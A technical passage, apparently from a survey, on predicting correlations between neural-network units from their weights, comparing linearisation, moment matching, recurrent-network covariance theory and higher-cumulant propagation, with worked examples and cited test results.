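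| Mean input, in standard deviations from threshold | Share of inputs that activate the unit | r = 0.5: correlation | r = 0.5: first term | r = −0.5: correlation | r = −0.5: first term | r = −1: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 above | 98% | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.99 |
| 1 above | 84% | 0.48 | 0.47 | −0.46 | −0.47 | −0.92 |
| At threshold | 50% | 0.43 | 0.37 | −0.31 | −0.37 | −0.47 |
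| 1 below | 16% | 0.31 | 0.18 | −0.10 | −0.18 | −0.10 |
| 2 below | 2% | 0.17 | 0.05 | −0.01 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

Units that are nearly always active behave almost linearly. For units whose mean input is two standard deviations below threshold, the first term contributes just over a quarter of the covariance at r = 0.5, and the second and third terms together contribute more than half.

Negative correlations shrink much more than positive ones because a ReLU's activity cannot fall below zero. Two units can be highly active together, but when one is highly active, the other's activity can only drop to zero. If they are never active at the same time, the average product of their activities is zero, so their covariance is minus the product of their means. Rarely active units have tiny means, so this lower limit is close to zero. When two such units have a measured correlation near zero, their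 inputs may therefore be unrelated or exactly opposed.

Rarely active units are common in trained language models. In *BitSparse*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how often feedforward units were at zero in two models with squared-ReLU activations. In a GPT-style model with 162 million parameters, the share of zero activations rose from about 50% at the start of training to 82%. In the trained Nemotron-H-8B, it was 92.7%. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) reports a milder version of this pattern in models without a ReLU, with effective sparsity arising even when neither the architecture nor the training enforces it.

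Squaring makes the distortion worse. At threshold, squared ReLU units turn correlations of 0.5 and −0.5 into 0.37 and −0.17. If every unit had a Gaussian input and output zero as often as the average unit in Nemotron-H-8B, the same correlations would become 0.19 and −0.02, and the first term would account for only about 12% of each unit's variance.

### What gains can and cannot correct

The first-term columns in the table use the true variances. A purely linear method would have to compute the variances from the first term too, and the gains would then cancel because γᵢγⱼ appears in both the covariance and the product of the standard deviations. It would therefore predict that the activation function leaves r unchanged. For units two standard deviations below threshold, it would predict 0.5, but the true value is 0.17.

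Gains do matter for the next layer, because they determine how much each unit contributes to later sums. Suppose two ReLU units have uncorrelated Gaussian inputs of variance 1. The first unit's mean input is two standard deviations above threshold, and the second's is at threshold. In the next layer, one unit adds their activities and another subtracts the second from the first. The raw weights, (1, 1) and (1, −1), give a predicted correlation of zero between the two sums. Multiplying the weights by the gains, 0.98 and 0.5, raises the prediction to 0.59. The true value is 0.48, so including the gains removes most of the error but overshoots, because the second unit's activity varies more than its gain implies.

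The missing variance is easy to add back if most correlations are weak. For two units at threshold with r = 0.05, the terms after the first make up less than 2% of the covariance, but they make up 27% of each unit's variance, where r = 1. The covariance matrix after the activation function is then close to the linear prediction plus an extra amount on the diagonal, as if each unit had added its own independent noise.

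*Deterministic equivalent and error universality of deep random features learning* (2023) uses this picture for wide networks with random weights, describing each layer as a noisy linear one. *Asymptotics of Learning with Deep Structured (Random) Features* (Schröder, Dmitriev and colleagues, 2024) extends it to random weights that are correlated and can depend on earlier layers. The covariance still follows a linear recursion through the weight matrices. Predictions based on this recursion matched the learning curves of some trained networks, but only those whose weights had stayed close to their random starting values. The theory also assumes that activities average zero, which is not true of ReLU activities.

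This brings back the independent noise of the brain models, which seemed out of place in a layered network. Here the activation function determines the noise level, so nobody has to guess or fit it. Because the noise also grows and shrinks with the unit's activity, rescaling a ReLU unit's weights doesn't change the predicted correlations, as it would with a fixed noise level. The approximation is inaccurate for strongly correlated pairs, which are often the ones an interpretability researcher cares about.

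### Residual connections keep correlations closer to linear

If a variable is jointly Gaussian with a unit's input, its covariance with the unit's activity is exactly the gain times its covariance with the input. Kuang and Lin (2026) use this fact in *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks*. A linear method with the right gains is therefore exact for the covariance between a network's Gaussian inputs and its first hidden layer. The later terms that the linear method omits appear only when both variables have passed through an activation function.

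This helps in residual networks. If x is a unit's value before the layer and the layer adds φ(x), the covariance between two such units has four parts:

Cov(xᵢ, xⱼ) + Cov(xᵢ, φ(xⱼ)) + Cov(φ(xᵢ), xⱼ) + Cov(φ(xᵢ), φ(xⱼ))

The first three are exactly linear. With ReLU and inputs of mean 0 and variance 1, the correlations change as follows:

| Correlation of inputs | After ReLU alone | After adding ReLU to the input |
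|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| −0.5 | −0.31 | −0.47 |
| −1 | −0.47 | −0.92 |

The benefit depends on how large the layer's contribution is compared with what it is added to. It applies to the sums but not to the hidden units inside a block, because their activities have no bypass.

### When linearisation is safe

Many methods approximate the average slope by the slope at the mean input. Kuang and Lin show how large the resulting error can be, using a one-unit network that computes the sine of a Gaussian input with mean 0 and variance σ². The slope at zero is 1, so the linear prediction for the output's variance is σ². The true variance is (1 − e^(−2σ²))/2, which never exceeds one half. For σ² = 100 the prediction is 200 times the true variance, and the error grows without bound as σ² increases.

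When the variance is moderate, the average slope predicts the output variance better than the slope at the mean does. At σ² = 1, the true output variance is 0.43, while the average slope gives 0.37 and the slope at the mean gives 1. But at σ² = 100, the rising and falling parts of the sine cancel, so the average slope is practically zero and the linear prediction misses nearly all of the variance. Sine units also reduce an input correlation of 0.5 to 0.01 when the inputs have a standard deviation of 3.

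ReLU causes a similar problem. If a unit's mean input is below threshold, the slope at the mean is zero, so the shortcut predicts that the unit never varies.

Kuang and Lin also prove how fast each method's error shrinks as the input variance falls. They assume that the inputs are Gaussian with deviations of typical size ε, and that the activation function's first four derivatives are bounded. They measure error by the largest difference between the true and predicted averages of any sufficiently smooth function of the output. For linearisation around the mean, this error generally shrinks in proportion to ε². For moment matching, which keeps the exact mean and covariance at each layer, it shrinks in proportion to ε⁴. The result holds for any fixed number of layers, although the constants of proportionality grow with the weights.

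Linearisation is somewhat more accurate for correlations than the theorem suggests. Its leading error is in the mean, because curvature shifts the average output and a straight-line approximation leaves out that shift. This error does not affect correlations within the layer, but it does give the next layer the wrong slopes. As ε shrinks, the first term in the covariance series falls as ε² and the later ones as ε⁴ or faster, so the correlation after the activation function approaches r as long as the slope at the mean is not zero.

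GELU is a smooth variant of ReLU that many language models use. When its inputs have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, it turns a correlation of −0.5 into −0.30, about the same as ReLU does. When the standard deviation is 0.1, the correlation becomes −0.49.

The theorem does not cover ReLU, because its slope jumps at zero. If the mean input is exactly at threshold, reducing the input variance only scales down the activities, so an input correlation of −0.5 becomes an activity correlation of −0.31 at any variance. If the mean is below threshold, reducing the variance distorts the correlation more, because fewer inputs reach the threshold, as in the lower rows of the first table. Only units whose mean input is above threshold become more linear as the variance shrinks. *Linking structure and activity in nonlinear spiking networks* gives the same condition for model neurons with a threshold: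 linear theory should work well as long as input fluctuations do not push the neurons below it.

The safe conditions are therefore fairly narrow. They fit small disturbances around one input, such as noise added to a single image, much better than variation across a whole data set.

### Moment matching

Instead of linearising, one can use the whole series at every layer. This is moment matching, and Wright and colleagues set it out as a short algorithm:

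1. Start with the mean vector and covariance matrix **S** of the inputs.
2. Multiply the mean by **W** and add the biases, and compute **WSW**ᵀ. This gives the exact mean and covariance of the totals entering the units.
3. Treat these totals as jointly Gaussian, and compute the mean and covariance of the activities after the activation function.
4. Use the results as the inputs to the next layer, and repeat.

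Only step 3 is approximate. If the data are Gaussian, it is exact for the first hidden layer, because weighted sums of Gaussian variables are Gaussian. From the second layer on, the sums contain activities that have passed through an activation function, so they may not be Gaussian.

Suppose the two inputs to the earlier network of units A, B and C are Gaussian, with the same variances as before, 4 and 1, and all three units are ReLUs. The totals entering A and B still have variance 5 and correlation 0.6. The outputs of A and B each have variance 1.70, and their covariance is 0.90, so their correlation is 0.53. The total entering C is A's output minus B's, so its variance is 1.70 + 1.70 − 2 × 0.90, which comes to 1.61 with unrounded values. Linear propagation with gains would have given 1.

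These values are all exact, but the next step is an approximation. Treating C's total as Gaussian gives C an average activity of 0.51 and a variance of 0.55, while the true values are 0.40 and 0.65. They differ because C's total is exactly zero on the 35% of inputs where neither A nor B is active, whereas a Gaussian variable has zero probability of taking any one exact value. In a wide layer, each total is the sum of many activities, and it is usually much closer to Gaussian if those activities are not too strongly related.

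For step 3, Wright and colleagues truncate their series. Kuang and Lin instead use closed formulas for ReLU, GELU, sine, a step function and a smooth sigmoid, with or without residual connections. They have no formula for the softmax function that turns an attention head's match scores into attention weights, so the method does not yet cover a whole transformer.

Moment matching takes less computation than sampling only when the sample is large. Kuang and Lin point out that its computation grows with the cube of a layer's width, because of the product **WSW**ᵀ, while the computation for running the network on one input grows only with the square. For a layer of 1,000 units that receives input from another 1,000, the product takes about 2 billion multiplications. Running the layer on one input takes a million, and adding that input's activities to a running covariance estimate takes another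 million. Moment matching therefore takes about as much computation as sampling 1,000 inputs, which would estimate a weak correlation with a standard error of roughly 0.03. For prediction alone, moment matching is worth using only if its errors are smaller than that.

In Kuang and Lin's timing tests on a residual network with five hidden layers of 400 GELU units, moment matching took 88 milliseconds and sampling 65,536 inputs took 1.79 seconds. Tracking only each unit's variance could save more time, but it would give no correlations, and even the variances could be badly wrong. If m units all copy one input of variance 1 and the next unit averages them, that unit's variance is also 1, but a method that treats the m units as independent predicts 1/m.

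### Accuracy on random and trained networks

Wright and colleagues first tested the series on a single pair of ReLU units with r = 0.5, input variances of 1, and mean inputs from −5 to 5. The largest error in the covariance was 0.020 with one term and 0.0004 with four, compared with 0.116 for an approximation that another group published in 2019.

The first of these figures overstates the linear term's accuracy. For two units at threshold, omitting the later terms gives an error of 0.020 in a covariance of 0.145. Two standard deviations below threshold, the error is only 0.0007, but the covariance is 0.0009. A test of absolute errors in covariance therefore gives little weight to rarely active units, even though the linear term predicts their correlations least accurately.

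It is less clear how many terms a user needs. Thompson, St-Onge and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions*, say the series needs at least four terms in practice to outperform the 2019 approximation. The figure of 0.116 is a maximum, so both statements could be right if that approximation is usually close and occasionally far off.

For whole networks, Wright and colleagues compared the predicted variance of the outputs with the variance over 75,000 sampled inputs. They repeated each comparison 200 times with different input distributions. A ratio of 1 between the two variances would mean perfect agreement.

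| Network | Sampled variance divided by predicted variance, average | Same ratio for an earlier piecewise-linear method |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 4 layers, random weights | 1.010 | 1.155 |
| Fully connected, 8 layers, random weights | 1.016 | 1.067 |
| Convolutional, 4 layers, random weights | 1.007 | 1.222 |
| Convolutional, 8 layers, random weights | 1.009 | 1.184 |
| Convolutional, trained on handwritten digits | 1.001–1.009, depending on the output | 1.38–1.73 |

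The error is below 1% for the trained network, which is the most relevant case. The covariances between its ten outputs were about as accurate on average, but the ratios varied more between repetitions. All the average ratios are slightly above 1, so the method tends to underestimate the variance slightly.

However, this test addressed robustness to noise. It added Gaussian noise to one test image at a time, which suits the method because it assumes Gaussian inputs. A set of digit images instead forms clusters, one or more for each digit, so no single Gaussian describes it well. The test also compared outputs rather than hidden units. It therefore shows that training does not by itself make moment matching inaccurate, but it does not show how well the method would predict which hidden units are active together on real data.

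Thompson and McCrory checked their exact formulas on a trained network with 12 hidden ReLU units, which estimates the health of lithium-ion cells from two measurements. Over 40 test cases, the difference between the formulas' results and the sampled estimates shrank as the inverse square root of the number of samples, up to a million. The remaining difference was therefore sampling error, as expected for a single hidden layer with Gaussian inputs.

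Kuang and Lin tested harder cases, using 36 networks with three inputs, one output, and either 5 hidden layers of 400 units or 20 of 100. About half the networks had random weights, and the rest were trained to fit ten random points. Each network received inputs with small, medium and large variance. Kuang and Lin scored the predictions by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predicted output distribution and a Gaussian with the true mean and variance. This divergence measures the mismatch between two distributions and is zero when they are identical.

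For inputs with a variance of 100, the median ratio of linearisation's divergence to moment matching's was about 340. With a variance of 0.01, where linearisation should do well, moment matching still had the lower divergence in all 32 cases where linearisation gave a finite result. These are strong results for the mean and variance of an output, but they don't directly test correlations, because the networks had only one output. The networks were also trained to fit ten random points, which is far from ordinary training.

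### Where moment matching fails

Kuang and Lin also construct a network on which their own method fails. The first unit outputs 2 if its Gaussian input is positive and 0 otherwise. The second outputs a large number α if the first unit's activity exceeds 3, which never happens, so its output is always 0. Moment matching keeps only the first unit's mean and variance, both 1. A Gaussian variable with that mean and variance exceeds 3 about 2% of the time, so the method predicts an output variance of about 0.02α², which can be made arbitrarily large by increasing α.

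In a simpler example, a ReLU unit's only input comes from an earlier ReLU unit, with weight −1 and no bias. Its total is never positive, so its output is always zero. But when the earlier unit's mean total is at threshold, moment matching predicts that the second unit is active on 25% of inputs.

Non-Gaussian data can cause errors in the first layer. In the earliest example, units A and B had a correlation of 0.6 across four samples. A ReLU turns their activities into 3, 1, 0, 0 and 1, 3, 0, 0, whose correlation is 0.33, whereas the Gaussian formula gives 0.53. Swapping the two inputs made the correlation −0.6, which a ReLU strengthens to −0.67, although the formula predicts −0.35. The rules that negative correlations shrink and that activation functions never strengthen a correlation hold for Gaussian inputs, but not in general.

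Rarely active units undermine the Gaussian assumption for the layer that receives their output. Skewness, which measures how lopsided a distribution is, is zero for a Gaussian and falls with the square root of the number of independent terms in a sum. The sum of 100 independent, equally weighted ReLU units has a skewness of 0.16 if their mean input is at threshold. If their mean input is two standard deviations below threshold, the skewness is 1.2, and reducing it to 0.16 would take about 5,600 units. Weights of mixed sign cancel some of the skew, but the sum still depends on the few units that are active.

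Thompson and colleagues found such effects in Bayesian networks, in which the weights are random and the input is fixed. They applied moment matching to trained networks with 8 to 256 units in the last hidden layer. The method predicted the average output correctly but underestimated how often extreme outputs occurred. They attribute this underestimate to predictions that depend on a few rarely active units. With 128 units, the 2019 version of the method assigned probabilities that were wrong by at most 0.017 for a typical input and 0.064 for the worst one. In a separate example, the errors were largest for inputs unlike the training data. Moment matching is thus least reliable for unusual inputs and rare events, where sampling also takes a lot of computation.

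## Recurrent networks with nonlinear units

The steady-state covariance method carries over more directly to recurrent networks than to layered ones. In a recurrent network, as in the brain models, a fluctuation can travel around a loop back to the unit where it began, and the activity can settle into a steady state. Because the units are nonlinear, however, the connection matrix needs a correction before it goes into the Lyapunov equation.

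### Linearising around a fixed point

Let xᵢ be the total input to unit i, f(xᵢ) its activity, and **b** the biases plus any constant external input. The noise-driven network is then

d**x** = (−**x** + **W**f(**x**) + **b**) dt + s d**B**

A fixed point is a state **x**₀ that the network would never leave without noise, so **x**₀ = **W**f(**x**₀) + **b**. For a small deviation **d** from it, f(**x**₀ + **d**) is approximately f(**x**₀) + **Gd**, where the diagonal matrix **G** holds the slope of f at each unit's fixed-point input. The constant terms cancel, which leaves

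d**d** = (−**d** + **WGd**) dt + s d**B**

This is the linear brain model with **W** replaced by **WG**. Each weight is multiplied by the slope of the sending unit, so a saturated unit, whose slope is near zero, passes on almost nothing. If every eigenvalue of **WG** has a real part below 1, the Lyapunov equation with **A** = −**I** + **WG** gives the covariance around the fixed point.

Finding **x**₀ means solving n nonlinear equations, usually by running the network without noise until it stops changing. If f(0) = 0, as for tanh, and **b** is zero, then **x**₀ = 0 is a solution and no search is needed. Otherwise the method no longer predicts activity without running the network. It still needs no recorded data, and a single noise-free run takes much less computation than sampling a covariance. But the run must be repeated for each constant input, and it finds only the state reached from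 its starting point.

A ReLU unit has a slope of 0 when silent and 1 when active, so **WG** is **W** without the outgoing connections of silent units. A different input can silence different units and so change **WG**. Biswas and Fitzgerald (2020), in *Geometric framework to predict structure from function in neural networks*, show that many weight matrices can share the same steady states. In their smallest example, a unit with two inputs must output 1 for the input (1, 1) and 0 for (1, −1). A linear unit needs weights of ½ and ½ to do this, but a ReLU unit can use any two weights that add up to 1, as long as the first is no larger than the second. Networks with identical fixed points can therefore have different covariances around them.

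Most trained recurrent networks update in discrete steps and have no internal noise. Their variation comes from the inputs, unless the network generates irregular activity of its own. For the update φ(**Wh** + **Ux**), let **G** hold the slopes of φ at the fixed point for the average input, and let **S** be the input covariance. If successive inputs are independent, the linearised covariance satisfies

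**C** = (**GW**)**C**(**GW**)ᵀ + **GUSU**ᵀ**G**

Real inputs are often correlated over time, which changes the correlations between units. Suppose two linear units receive the same input with weight 1. At each step, one also adds 0.5 times its own previous activity, and the other adds −0.5 times its own. If successive inputs are independent, the units' correlation is 0.60. If successive inputs have a correlation of 0.9, which decays geometrically over longer gaps, the units' correlation is 0.90. A description of a recurrent network's inputs therefore has to include how they covary across time steps.

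### One stable state or two

An example is a network of two tanh units that excite each other with weight w, with no biases and equal noise. Linearising at zero, where both slopes are 1, gives a correlation of w. The zero state is stable only for w below 1. For w above 1, the network has two stable states, with both units' inputs at m in one and −m in the other, where m is the positive solution of m = w tanh(m). The correlation around either state is w times the slope there.

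| Weight w | Input to each unit at the stable states | Slope | Predicted correlation around a state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 1.1 | 0.55 or −0.55 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| 1.5 | 1.29 or −1.29 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 1.92 or −1.92 | 0.08 | 0.17 |

Stronger coupling eventually lowers the predicted correlation because it pushes the units into the flat part of the curve. With the raw weights at w = 1.5, the closed formula for symmetric weights gives an impossible variance of −0.4s².

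The linear calculation also omits the network's switches between its two states. At w = 1.5 and s = 0.5, noise causes a switch every few hundred units of time. Both units change sign together, which adds m², or about 1.66, to each variance and to the covariance. Fluctuations around a state add only 0.15 to each variance and 0.06 to the covariance. Over a long recording the correlation is about 0.95, whereas the linear calculation gives 0.39.

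At w = 2, the same noise would take hundreds of thousands of time units to cause a switch. A recording that ends before the first switch would show a correlation near 0.17. Combining many recordings, half from each state, would again give a correlation close to 1.

If the network spends a share pₖ of its time near state k, and **m**ₖ and **C**ₖ are the mean and covariance there, the total covariance is

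**C** = Σ pₖ**C**ₖ + Σ pₖ(**m**ₖ − **m**)(**m**ₖ − **m**)ᵀ

where **m** is the overall mean. The Lyapunov equation approximates each **C**ₖ, and solving for the fixed points gives the **m**ₖ. The shares are harder to obtain. In a network trained to remember which of two signals it received, they depend on how often each signal occurs, which is not in the weights.

### When the weights are weak

When the weights are weak enough, solving for a fixed point is unnecessary. *Correlation structure of stochastic neural networks with generic connectivity matrices* (Fasoli and Faugeras, 2013) expands the covariance of a network of sigmoid units in powers of the weights and the noise. The first correction for connections multiplies each weight by the slope of the sending unit's sigmoid at the activity that unit would have with only its external input. This activity can be calculated separately for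 each unit.

The analysis keeps terms up to third order, and its expansion of the sigmoid converges only if the curve is not too steep. Some of the terms describe variation between networks with different random weights, and these vanish for a single trained network.

For the two tanh units, the leading terms give a correlation of w. This agrees with the linearised result at w = 0.5 but is impossible at w = 1.5, since a correlation cannot exceed 1. The expansion starts from unconnected units, each with a single resting level, so it cannot represent two stable states.

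### Chaos and the average slope

In a large network with strong random weights, activity may keep fluctuating irregularly even without noise or changing inputs. Such activity is chaotic if tiny differences between starting states grow exponentially. The network then never stays close to a fixed point, so linearising around one does not help, but a different linear description can still predict the covariance of the activity accurately.

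The theory began with linear networks. Hu and Sompolinsky (2022) calculated the eigenvalue distribution of the covariance matrix for a noise-driven linear network whose weights are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance g²/N, where N is the number of units. Shen and Hu (2025) report in *Covariance Spectrum in Nonlinear Recurrent Neural Networks* that this distribution has since matched recordings from zebrafish, mice and people, with g as the only parameter. However, relabelling the units would leave the eigenvalues unchanged, so a match doesn't show which pairs of units are correlated.

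The eigenvalues also give the dimension of the activity, roughly the number of independent patterns that share most of the variance. The dimension is the square of the eigenvalues' sum divided by the sum of their squares. In the linear random network, for covariances over long time windows, it is (1 − g²)² times the number of units, or 56% of the number of units at g = 0.5 and 4% at g = 0.9. The linear network is unstable for g above 1.

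Shen and Hu extended the calculation to tanh units, including chaotic networks. They multiply every weight by the average slope of tanh (the gain) instead of its slope at a fixed point, and treat the part of each unit's activity that the linear response doesn't explain as independent noise. They use a theory of a single typical unit to calculate the gain and the noise level from g and the strength of any external noise. With these values and the actual weights, they can predict the covariance of every pair of units without running the network.

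The calculation works because strong weights push the units into the flat parts of tanh, which lowers the gain. The product of g and the gain stays below 1 as long as the activity fluctuates, and approaches 0.94 as g grows. The equivalent linear network is therefore stable even when a linear network with the raw weights would be unstable.

Shen and Hu tested the formula on a chaotic network of 10,000 units with g = 5, and the predicted covariances closely matched the simulated ones. Correlations between units averaged 0.069 in size, compared with 0.0057 for the leftover parts that the theory treats as independent. The formula also worked for sparse connections and for networks with separate excitatory and inhibitory units. It failed when the weight from i to j was correlated with the weight from j to i, so Shen and Hu had to replace the gain with one that depends on the frequency of the fluctuations.

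Earlier work proposed the formula and supported it mainly with simulations. Clark (2026), in *Linear equivalence of nonlinear recurrent neural networks*, derived it for large networks with independent random weights. In a network of N units, typical covariances between units shrink as 1/√N and the formula's errors shrink as 1/N, so the relative error falls as 1/√N. In simulations with 100 to 10,000 units, the relative error fell slightly more slowly than 1/√N, which Clark attributes to the equivalent linear network being close to instability.

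The derivation also shows a problem with moment matching, which assumes that the total inputs to different units are jointly Gaussian. Under this assumption, the equation for the covariance lacks some of the terms that independent noise would produce in a linear network. The departures from a Gaussian distribution are as large as the covariances, because the same weights have already shaped the activity a unit receives. Clark recovers the missing terms by working out how two units disturb the rest of the network and how those disturbances return to them.

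Trained networks usually have nonzero biases and average activities. Clark covers such networks by giving each unit its own gain and noise level, and calculates the average activities from an equation containing the weights and biases. In the simulations, this version used a few network-wide averages measured from the activity, so the test was not based on weights alone.

### Trained weights are not independent

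These results assume that the weights are independent random numbers. Clark warns that correlated weights, or a few strong patterns added to random ones, would invalidate the derivation. Training produces this kind of structure.

The arrangement of trained weights can determine whether a network's activity is stable. *Complexity without chaos* (2012) trained random recurrent networks to produce stable patterns of activity over time, then shuffled the weights of one network among its existing connections. The shuffled network lost its stability, even though it kept the same connections and the same distribution of weights. A gain calculated only from the variance of the weights would be the same before and after the shuffle.

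*Connectivity Structure and Dynamics of Nonlinear Recurrent Neural Networks* (Clark, Marschall and colleagues, 2025) allows for more structure by building the weight matrix from many random patterns of different strengths. In its basic model, the dimension of the activity depends only on the variance of the weights and their effective rank, which measures how many patterns dominate. This structure can strongly affect the collective activity while leaving the activity of single units unchanged, so checking each unit's variance would not reveal an error in the assumed structure. However, the patterns are still random, and knowing the dimension is not enough to tell which units vary together.

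Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic (2017), in *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks*, studied networks whose weights combine a random part with a few structured patterns. They showed that the activity of such a network is low-dimensional and can be inferred from the geometry of the patterns. This suggests that, for trained networks, one could test whether the main directions of the weights match the principal components of the activity (the eigenvectors of its covariance matrix, in order of variance), which is simpler than predicting every correlation.

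### Strong weight directions can have little activity

The strongest directions of the weights need not match those of the activity, even in a linear network. Suppose the only connections are **W** = k**uu**ᵀ, where **u** is a pattern of length 1. Stability requires k to be below 1, so a very strong pattern must be inhibitory (k negative). For k = −9, the variance along **u**, the strongest direction of the weights, is a tenth of the variance in every other direction.

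*High-dimensional dynamics in low-dimensional networks* (2025) calls this effect low-rank suppression and demonstrates it in a network whose weights combine one dominant pattern with random values. When the input varied in many directions, the response did too, despite the dominant pattern.

One-way connections have the opposite effect. If unit 1 drives unit 2 with weight 4 and both receive equal noise, unit 2 has nine times the variance of unit 1. The first principal component lies within about 13 degrees of unit 2's axis. That axis is the main left singular vector of the weight matrix, the direction in which the weights push activity most strongly.

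Saturating units also allow strong excitation. In the two-unit network with w = 1.5, the line between the two stable states lies along (1, 1). The patterns (1, 1) and (1, −1) have the same singular value, but almost all the variance lies along (1, 1) because its eigenvalue is 1.5, while that of (1, −1) is −1.5. Singular values omit this sign, so they are not always the right way to rank directions.

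*Emergence of slow-switching assemblies in structured neuronal networks* (2015) instead ranks the weight directions by the real parts of their eigenvalues. It simulates untrained spiking networks and compares the leading directions with the same number of principal components, using the cosine of the smallest angle between the two sets as its score. A score near 1 therefore guarantees only that the sets nearly share one direction.

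### Tests on networks trained for a task

Hawes and Nolan (2026), in *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, found a close match in networks trained by reinforcement learning. A simulated agent moved along a track and had to stop in a reward zone. At each step the network received the agent's speed and three yes-or-no signals: whether the agent was on the track, whether it was in the reward zone, and whether it had received a reward. On half the trials the zone signal was missing, so the agent had to work out its location by adding up its speed over time.

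After training, the two largest singular values of the recurrent weights were on average 5.2 times the mean of the others. Their left singular vectors closely matched the first two principal components of the activity, and these components tracked the agent's location. Hawes and Nolan studied one representative agent in detail and found similar low-dimensional activity in other models from a set of 162 with varied architectures.

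Thus the weights of a trained network can reveal its main directions of activity, but not the variance along each direction, which is needed to predict correlations. The weaker directions also mattered for the task. When Hawes and Nolan kept only the five strongest components of the weight matrix, the agent still earned over 75% of rewards, but it needed at least 224 components to earn more than 99%. The weaker components corrected errors in the estimated location, especially at speeds unlike those in training.

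Directions of activity that explain little variance could also be important. The sixth principal component accounted for 4.1% of the variance, but holding it constant reduced performance on trials without the zone signal by 93%. A calculation could therefore reproduce most of the covariance matrix and still miss activity that the network depends on.

Line attractors in these networks would also be a problem for the steady-state calculation. While the agent moved, the activity was drawn towards a fixed point ahead of its current location. During unrewarded stops, the network had a line attractor, a continuous row of stable states that each stored a different location. After a small displacement along this line, the linearised network neither returns to its starting point nor moves further away. In continuous time, **WG** therefore has an eigenvalue of 1, so noise would accumulate without limit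 and the Lyapunov equation has no steady-state solution. The range of locations the agent visits, which depends on the task, limits the actual variance.

Theory for linear networks explains how training can produce a match. *Dynamics of learning to integrate in linear recurrent neural networks* (2025) considers networks that start with very small recurrent weights and learn to sum a noisy input over time. Training aligns the main direction of the recurrent weights with the direction along which the input enters, and the activity then lies almost entirely along that shared direction. But the activity was already almost one-dimensional before training because it followed the input, so a single dominant direction in the activity is not evidence that the recurrent weights produced it.

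Noise inside the network can reduce alignment. *A theory of noisy linear recurrent neural network learning dynamics* (2026) shows that during training, weights grow more slowly along directions with more noise, so they turn away from the noisiest ones. The learned weights may therefore make the least use of the directions in which noise causes the most variance.

The match also depends on the training objective. *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks* (Qian and Pehlevan, 2026) compared networks that had to recall a stimulus while keeping either their weights or their activity small. Keeping weights small favoured a few strong weight patterns and slow, persistent activity, whereas keeping activity small favoured many patterns and signals that grew briefly and then died away. In the networks with small activity, the directions with the most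 variance differed sharply from those that drove the output. Since weight decay penalises large weights, networks trained with it are more likely to have a few dominant weight patterns.

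## Depth, training and attention

Most of the methods so far summarise a layer's activity by its means and covariances. But two sets of activities with the same means and covariances can produce different correlations in the next layer.

### Dependencies among three units

Suppose units 1, 2 and 3 each take the values 1 and −1 equally often, and every pair of them is uncorrelated. In the next layer, ReLU unit P adds units 1 and 2 and has a bias of −1, so it is active only when both are 1. ReLU unit Q receives only unit 3, with weight 1. The correlation between P and Q depends on how unit 3 relates to the other two jointly:

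| Unit 3 | Average product of units 1, 2 and 3 | Correlation of P and Q |
|---|---|---|
| Equals unit 1 times unit 2 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Independent of both | 0 | 0 |
| Equals minus unit 1 times unit 2 | −1 | −0.58 |

Moment matching predicts zero in every row, because the totals entering P and Q are uncorrelated.

The middle column is the third cumulant of the three units, which is the average product of their deviations from the mean. A fourth cumulant is the average product of four deviations, minus the part that the covariances account for. Cumulants of third order and higher are zero for a Gaussian distribution, so they measure how far a layer's activity departs from Gaussian.

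In a wide network with random weights, these departures are small, and each unit's total is nearly Gaussian. The typical covariance between two units shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of units per layer. At width 256, it is roughly 0.06 when the variances are around 1.

Training can create much stronger dependencies among particular units. In the first row of the table, unit 3 is 1 when units 1 and 2 agree and −1 when they differ. A network might well learn to make this comparison. A layer of 256 units has about 2.8 million distinct third cumulants, and training could make a few of them large and then adjust the weights in later layers to use them.

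### Cumulant propagation

The paper by Wu and colleagues, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), extends the layer-by-layer calculation to higher cumulants. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Choose the highest order K to track, and start with the cumulants of the inputs. For independent Gaussian inputs with mean 0 and variance 1, the covariance matrix is the identity and all other cumulants are zero.
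2. At each weight matrix, apply **W** once for every unit that a cumulant involves. Covariances follow the familiar rule **WSW**ᵀ. For third cumulants, the new value for units a, b and c is the sum of WₐᵢW_bⱼW_cₖκᵢⱼₖ over all i, j and k. This step is exact if the incoming cumulants are.
3. At each activation function, compute the output cumulants from the input cumulants with a series, and drop the terms beyond a chosen point.
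4. Repeat for every layer, then read off the mean of the output.

The series in step 3 generalises the covariance series given earlier for Gaussian inputs. Let γᵢ be unit i's gain, and let δᵢ be the rate at which the gain rises with the unit's mean input. The leading contribution of third cumulants to the covariance of two units is then

½(δᵢγⱼκᵢᵢⱼ + γᵢδⱼκᵢⱼⱼ)

where κᵢᵢⱼ is the third cumulant that counts unit i's total twice and unit j's once. In the first row of the table, counting P's total twice and Q's once gives 2, and the other third cumulant is zero. With δ = 0.22 for P and γ = 0.5 for Q, the formula gives a covariance of 0.11. The true value is 0.125, so one extra term recovers most of what moment matching misses.

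Activation functions also create third cumulants where there were none. For three different units with Gaussian inputs, the leading terms are δᵢγⱼγₖCᵢⱼCᵢₖ and two similar products, where Cᵢⱼ is the covariance of the total inputs to units i and j. A method that tracks only covariances discards these terms at every layer.

A short series leaves out too much of any cumulant in which the same unit appears more than once, such as a variance. Wu and colleagues therefore expand powers of the activation function as well as the function itself. For K = 2, this means computing each unit's variance exactly, assuming Gaussian inputs, while keeping only the first term for covariances. The result is the noisy linear layer described earlier.

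This treatment, together with a further correction for odd K, made the mean squared error fall as 1/nᴷ in ReLU networks with four hidden layers. Without the two changes, the error stopped falling as width increased.

Tracking third cumulants directly takes on the order of n⁴ operations per layer. The team found a factorised representation that gives the same answer in about n³ operations, the same order as computing **WSW**ᵀ, although the constant factor grows with depth.

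### What depth does to the errors

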